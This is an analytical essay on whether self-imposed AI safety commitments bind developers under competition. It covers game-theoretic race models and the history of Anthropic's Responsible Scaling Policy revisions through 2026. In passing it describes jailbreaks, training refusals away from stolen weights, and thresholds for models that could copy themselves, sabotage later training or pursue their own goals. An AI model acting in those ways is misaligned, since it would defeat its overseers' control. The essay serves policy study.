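# Whether a self-imposed commitment can bind an AI developer while its rivals race

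## What it means for an AI company to bind itself

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies can afford to do this. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, named the four biggest: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They compete for the same customers, investors and researchers.

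AI companies have also made promises about models they have not built yet, because they worry that a future model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or slip out of its makers' control. These promises appear in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, whose highest capability level is Critical.

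### The if-then promise, and who can rewrite it

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are ready. X is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

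Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons advice. The threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person, question by question, until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are necessary because users keep finding jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get round a model's training to refuse) and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot manage both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once tests show the threshold is close.

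A conditional commitment is appealing partly because people with opposite expectations can accept it. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is a year away expects the commitment to produce real safeguards within a year, while someone who thinks such a model will never arrive expects to pay for little more than some testing.

The testing is a weak point, though. The ideal experiment, which nobody is going to run, would give untrained volunteers a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Developers mostly use easier proxies, such as questions about biology and chemistry, reasoning that a model that fails these would be little help in making a weapon. When a model passes, someone has to make a judgment, and that person usually works for the company. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI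 research, but conceded that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see a bad incentive in its own design, because the company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so triggers costly safeguards or a pause.

The company can also change its own commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. No regulator, customer or rival has a vote. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Version 3.4 was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth of 2026.

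Many of those revisions were minor, and some tightened the policy. But in one small case from 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months, on the ground that rushed tests are worse tests. That may well be true, but a company that can extend a deadline after missing it is not very tightly bound by it.

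### Four kinds of commitment

Companies use the word "commitment" for promises that differ a great deal in how easily they can get out of them.

The weakest commitment is a statement of intent. The company names a goal and, if it misses, owes only an explanation. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, is an example. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress publicly.

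A unilateral pledge is a promise that a company makes alone and that holds whatever its rivals do. Most readers took the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as such a pledge. It said the company would neither train nor deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. But the policy also contained an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeded without equivalent ones, so Williams and Freund regard the old commitments as conditional in principle. Anthropic withdrew the opening pledge in February 2026. Its remaining unilateral pledges are more modest, such as maintaining its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

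A conditional pledge is a promise to act with restraint if named rivals do the same. An if-then commitment depends instead on facts about the model, though a single promise can include both kinds of condition. For example, Anthropic promises in its current policy to match or exceed its competitors' precautions against catastrophic risk, and to delay its own extremely capable models until it can. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or will soon, can argue convincingly that they have contained that risk.

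A legal duty is an obligation that a legislature or regulator imposes and the company cannot waive. Williams and Freund trace parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to the companies' own frameworks. They note that Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. So a company can have a framework that its board may rewrite as it sees fit and a second document, covering much the same dangers, that has to satisfy a statute.

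Ceremony can obscure whether a commitment is legally binding or conditional on what other companies do. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published the same day. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. A president's involvement does not make them legal duties, and signing together does not by itself make one company's commitments conditional on what the other five do. The same is true of the commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

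### A test of binding

Only a company's conduct can show whether a promise of any of these kinds has an effect. A promise has bound a company when the company accepts a disadvantage it would not have accepted without the promise, at a time when it would benefit from breaking it.

In this test, breaking a pledge "would pay" if the company would gain money, rank or influence by dropping it, before subtracting any losses that come from having promised. The company might lose reputation, staff, capital or customers, or face legal penalties. If those losses are what stops it from breaking the pledge, the pledge has worked.

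Suppose a developer, Alder, promises not to release any model that can coach amateurs in making pathogens unless its filters reliably block such conversations. In spring, Alder releases a model that is too weak at biology to do this. Alder has kept its promise, but a company that had made no promise would have done the same. In summer, Alder finishes a model that can coach amateurs. It already has good filters, because hospital chains refused to buy without them, so it releases that model too. Alder has complied both times, but its record doesn't show what it would do under pressure.

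In autumn a third model crosses the threshold and gets past the filters. The engineers want to delay its release by four months. A rival is launching a comparable model in two weeks, and Alder's sales staff expect the delay to cost $2 billion in contracts. If Alder waits, and would have released the model without the pledge, then the pledge has bound it.

Alternatively, the board meets on Tuesday and approves management's proposal to replace "reliably block" with "take reasonable measures to block". The company posts the new text with a log of changes, and the model goes on sale on Thursday. Alder has violated nothing, and an outside reviewer might well give it a clean report. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions of its own policy, for example, covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". Yet the pledge was meant for this situation, and it failed to bind Alder, which did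 what it would have done without one.

That verdict covers only whether the promise constrained the company. The board could still have been right not to keep it. Perhaps the filters added little, or perhaps Alder's absence would have left the market to a more reckless competitor.

Restraint alone does not prove that a pledge works, either. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a finished product is usually expensive, but the pause would be evidence for pledges only if an earlier promise had called for it and Anthropic would otherwise have released the models. Companies also hold back products because their managers are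 frightened, or because they expect a lawsuit.

The hard part of the test is showing what the company "would not have done without the pledge", since no one can observe how the same company would have acted had it never made one. The evidence has to be indirect: what rivals without such a pledge did in the same months, what people involved in the decision later told others about it, and whether there was a release date and whether it changed.

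### The rival positions

One camp holds that only law or mutual agreement can bind a developer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* stated in May 2024 that safety frameworks are "voluntary and unenforceable", and that a company can break one with little consequence. Even a well-intentioned company loses customers and technical ground if it adopts a safeguard that its rivals skip. Since every company knows this, each has reason to expect the others to break their pledges. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which argues both sides, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all held back but each does better by defecting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the arc of technology in general "bends toward money" unless regulation changes what is profitable. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,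 two former members of OpenAI's board, also concluded that AI companies cannot govern themselves. By 2026 the developers were using parts of the argument. One Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

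The other camp holds that pressure from the public, employees, investors and partners has real force. Amodei, its most prominent member, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a "Race to the Top" that works largely through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar dynamic at times with customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate these effects because nobody coordinates them. A public pledge gives all these people something definite to hold a company to. Wildeford adds that a company making a pledge knows that government and the public are watching, and that backsliding can bring outrage and then legislation. A reader with experience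 of voluntary commitments in other industries, replying to the Center for AI Safety, listed what a company risks by abandoning one, including the distrust of regulators and its own staff, liability for deceptive advertising if it sold products on the strength of its safety practices, and claims from shareholders it misled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company need not wait for legislation before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei does not think pressure is enough by itself, and his essay also outlines a law.

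A middle course is to make pledges conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic argued for a version of this in June 2026, saying that a pause by one lab would merely change who leads. Quartz (2026) reported that the company thinks a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. A promise of the form "we will wait if you wait" never obliges a company to stand still while a competitor pulls ahead, because the competitor's advance releases it. This makes it easier for a board to sign, and the board can do so before any legislature acts. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wants labs to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing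 automated AI development. Conditional pledges depend on verification, the means by which others can check that a company is doing what it promised. Anthropic acknowledges that this is difficult. It says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a lab that quietly carried on while the others stopped could end up in the lead.

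## Why competition makes a one-sided pledge costly to keep

A company will keep a pledge as long as breaking it would cost more than it would gain. In the earlier example, Alder expected to lose $2 billion in contracts by delaying its third model, so breaking its pledge would save it $2 billion. If breaking it would also cost Alder $2.5 billion, because engineers would leave and hospital chains would stop trusting it, Alder will keep the pledge. Then a second rival announces a comparable model, and Alder's sales staff now expect the delay to lose $3 billion. Alder would now be better off breaking the pledge, even though neither the pledge nor the model has changed.

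A rival's advance raises the gain from breaking the pledge, because customers who might have waited can now go to the rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that an early entrant can also secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and make it hard for customers to switch. It adds that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research, so the size of the early entrant's advantage in AI is an assumption.

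Competition fairly reliably raises Alder's gain from breaking its pledge, but it raises the penalty only in particular circumstances. A better product from a competitor gives Alder's staff and customers no new reason to punish a broken promise. If the competitor has dropped a similar pledge, the penalty probably falls, because Alder can say that everyone is doing it. Williams and Freund feared this effect when Anthropic loosened its policy, writing that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The penalty rises if a rival's model does visible harm and frightens the public, or if all the other companies keep their pledges and Alder would be the only one to break its own.

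A laboratory game offers some evidence that people respond to rivals this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but it increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and falling behind seemed to have the same effect. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was significant in only some of those analyses. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophic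 model would endanger everyone.

### Three games between two companies

Shared danger can change whether a company prefers to race. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready or race ahead. The table gives each company's points, counting money, rank and exposure to danger but not any penalty for breaking a promise. In the unequal game, the first company is the leader and the second is the follower.

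| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Unequal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| First holds back, second races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First races, second holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced. If the first company unilaterally pledges not to race and keeps its word, the pledge doesn't restrain the second, which races and gets 4 points while the first gets none.

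A conditional pledge can do better. If the first company will hold back only while the second does, the second gets 3 points for holding back and 1 for racing, so it holds back. This works only if the first company learns what its rival is doing soon enough to respond. The first company would also gain an extra point by racing once its rival holds back, so it must lose more than one point for breaking the pledge.

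In the assurance game, a lone racer gets only 2 because it shares in the danger it creates. Each company now prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Say the first company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should hold back if *p* is above one half. (In the prisoner's dilemma racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so no amount of trust is enough.)

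A unilateral pledge can succeed here because once the second company is sure that the first will hold back, its best choice is to hold back too. But a rival that underestimates the danger may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma and race anyway, in which case the company that pledged gets 0. A conditional pledge can produce the same mutual restraint without that risk. It also gives the rival a stronger reason to hold back, since racing would now earn it 1 instead of 2.

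The follower in the unequal game gains from racing whatever the leader does. If both stop, it stays in second place, while if both race it has a chance of overtaking. A unilateral pledge by the leader lets the follower race unopposed. A conditional pledge protects the leader but does not prevent the race, because the follower prefers the 2 points from racing to the 1 point from a joint halt. If the follower pledged to hold back, the leader would hold back too, but the follower would then gain 2 points by breaking its pledge. To deter this, its staff, customers and investors would have to impose twice the penalty that was enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

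A payment from the leader to the follower might solve this. Askell and colleagues note that when mutual restraint creates more total value but leaves one company worse off, companies are more likely to cooperate if they can bargain over the proceeds. In the table, a joint halt is worth 4 points in total and a race is worth 3. If the leader gave the follower 1.5 points, perhaps as a share of revenue, the leader would have 1.5 and the follower 2.5, and both would be better off than if they raced.

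### How careful a racing company will be

The table treats racing as all or nothing, but a company can also race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

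A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that victory now carries ε more risk. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

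Knowing more about rivals usually increases the risk. In the same example with two teams, making everyone's capability public raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut precautions, so if capability matters enough, extra teams can reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own.

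Each team in this model chooses its precautions once and cannot answer a rival's restraint with its own, which weakens the model's apparent evidence against the outside checking that a conditional pledge needs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and change speed as they go, and finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. That model seems closer to the situation of companies that release several AI models a year and read each other's test results.

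### When cooperation is feasible

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, agreed that AI companies could race to the bottom on safety but thought the incentives could change. They also doubted that the AI race has a single finish line. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and because they would deal with each other repeatedly, each has a reason to build trust early and avoid retaliation.

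By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which leaves companies free to compete on research. A company should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates, *a* is the value of cooperating together, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of defecting alone and *d* of both defecting. This is the calculation that gave one half in the assurance game. Cooperation becomes more attractive if companies trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less when a rival lets them down, win less by exploiting a rival, or suffer more when everyone defects.

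Outside pressure can change a company's incentives. Customers who pay extra for safe products make developing safely more profitable, while liability for harm makes cutting corners less profitable. Drug companies also benefit from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, lawsuits and customers generally keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them pay for more of the harm. A pledge can increase trust between rivals, but only if they believe it. Distrust can also spread, because a company that visibly trusts its rivals less gives them reason to trust it less.

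Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but some changes that solve an assurance game would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. A modest fine or a little more openness might therefore be enough in a market that resembles an assurance game but useless in one that resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

### What a lead buys

Both papers conclude that close competition makes restraint harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could win by taking greater risks and would prefer that to losing.

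A pledge to pause development is easier to keep when a company has a large lead. If its rivals carry on at the same speed, a company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be six weeks ahead. It loses some sales but keeps its rank. A company with a two-week lead that makes the same pause ends up four weeks behind. The same pledge can therefore become much harder to keep within a few months if the company's lead shrinks.

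The leading AI models were close in capability in autumn 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Index points do not convert neatly into months, but no company could count on staying first through a long pause.

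The lead over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, was longer. Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. If the gap is similar in other fields, the top three companies could stop together for several months without open-weight developers overtaking them. If only one of the three stopped, the others might overtake it within weeks.

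Some pauses also delay progress by much less than their length. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks while its other research went on. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat understates the delay. Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

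Pauses like these, which put a company at little disadvantage, are easy to promise but provide little extra time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. On either estimate, a company that waits only as long as its lead allows will not wait long enough.

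### Which game the companies are playing

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gave the common view that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on competition between states, Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, argue that the danger is too widely shared for that. They call the race a trust dilemma, which is close to the assurance game, and argue that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy because racing makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

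Shared danger does not guarantee an assurance game, though. If the winner takes nearly everything, a developer can still do better by racing while its rivals hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" where competition drives companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

The size of the danger matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is stable and earns the firms more than slowing down together would, so they face no dilemma, even if the race is bad for everyone else. At moderate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game. At high risk, permanent racing by both firms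 is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if the follower never does.

The temptation to race can be small. In one moderate-risk example from a model of competing firms, a leader slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. A fairly modest penalty for breaking a pledge would outweigh a gain of that size. But the firms in the model see each other's progress and know the risk exactly, unlike real companies.

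Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Speaking for himself, he has argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. That alone doesn't prove his point, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a rival that stopped. But such a company would still rather have everyone stop than have everyone race. If the companies behind the frontier prefer that everyone race, Karnofsky is right, and a rival's promise to stop if others do will not persuade them to stop.

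The leader's enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is poor evidence on this point. Karpf observed that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, but that is easier to accept for a company whose advantage the slowdown would preserve. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, because it prefers a joint halt to a general race, but it would cheat once the others had stopped.

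Different promises may also involve different games. *GT-HarmBench*, a 2026 test of how AI models handle strategic conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. This distinction fits what Anthropic has been willing to promise alone. It has committed to its existing weapons protections and, since September, to access for outside evaluators who work inside the company, while Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to joint action. A weapons filter costs a company some sales and annoys some customers, but a company that stops training can fall behind its rivals.

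### Whether a cautious company's pause makes the world less safe

A company might be willing to fall behind for the sake of safety, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that this could backfire. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, so the argument is a forecast.

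The argument that a cautious company's pause hands the lead to a less careful rival assumes that the pause lasts longer than the company's lead. It also assumes that the new leader will be less careful, but under the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, the new leader can be either more or less careful. With three teams at capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, full enmity and public information, the leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it drops out, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. But if the capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the leader's departure lowers the risk from 90% to 60%, because the new leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, whereas the old one was only 0.1 ahead.

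Rivals may also slow down if the leader pauses. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that stops should remove some of that acceleration. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent chose it. Karnofsky expects the opposite from AI companies. He thinks a lone pause would look alarmist in the current political climate and help rivals raise money and recruit.

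The claim about safety research is weaker, at least for a short pause. In his September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A company that stops training larger models can keep studying the ones it has. Over a longer pause, it might lose the revenue and researchers this work needs, and its findings might no longer apply to its rivals' newer systems.

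Anthropic's argument is therefore most convincing when the pause would be long and the company has a short lead and much better safeguards than its competitors. Even then, it is awkward to let that company judge whether the argument applies. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

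## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, relying on the argument about less careful rivals. The withdrawal is the main example supporting the view that unilateral pledges fail under competition. But the promise always had exceptions, and the man who led the rewrite says competition was not the main problem.

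### The promise of 2023

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be useful to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. It could deploy the model only if experts tried to misuse it and found no risk of catastrophe.

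Anthropic promised in bold type to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these procedures. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, because a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own model to pose one.

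The pause commitment had one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote as applying in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. A competitor's weaker filters alone would not have qualified. Anthropic also said it would revise the policy as it learned more, so nobody could reasonably have expected the text to stay the same. The later dispute was about whether those revisions could include removing the pause.

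### How the exception grew

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky and advised Anthropic on its version. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR published a general proposal with a broader escape clause than Anthropic's. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could.

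Under METR's clause, a company could keep scaling if it thought other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Having to admit this would have made the clause embarrassing to use.

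Anthropic adopted a broad exception of its own in October 2024, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add only a small amount of risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR's version required a company to try lobbying before it relaxed its safeguards, whereas Anthropic could relax them first.

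The clause had little effect on how Anthropic presented the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new version as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the policy itself, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Someone who read only the summary would have seen a firm promise and missed the clause.

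Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, because it now considered this needlessly complex. In May, the same month it put its ASL-3 protections into effect, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons advice was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it. Karnofsky has since said that some staff had understood ASL-3 to require protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

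### What version 3.0 replaced

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a complete rewrite. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thought every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
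| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Sabotaging important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
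| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log critical development work, test its safeguards and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that states, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The old policy presented some of the measures in the right-hand column as Anthropic's own obligations. The most demanding was to protect model weights against theft by states, roughly Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if its competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will add more if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

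The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, the rewrite replaced it with a threshold that requires a model to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

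Anthropic did take on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models used only inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because its rivals pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules keep part of METR's public admission, though Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a broken promise to pause.

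Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the promise to pause. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy did not cover, and presented this as a clarification. It later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version guarantees the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also redefines the research threshold again, and Anthropic concedes that the onset of rapid self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

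### Anthropic's official reasons

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone. Anthropic gives three reasons why this did not happen.

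Anthropic found the evidence less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

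The political climate had also turned against regulation, as governments prioritised competitiveness and growth. And the highest safety levels might require measures that Anthropic could not implement alone. The company's example is RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations. RAND considers this level "currently not possible". The example somewhat overstates the problem, because the security standard Anthropic moved into its industry-wide recommendations was Level 4. Anthropic had never defined most of the requirements for its highest safety levels.

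This left Anthropic the option of defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month, says the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. He says the reason was not that current models had become very dangerous, or that Anthropic had just realised that strong regulation was unlikely. He also says he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, but the policy he helped write justifies the change by citing "a collective action problem".

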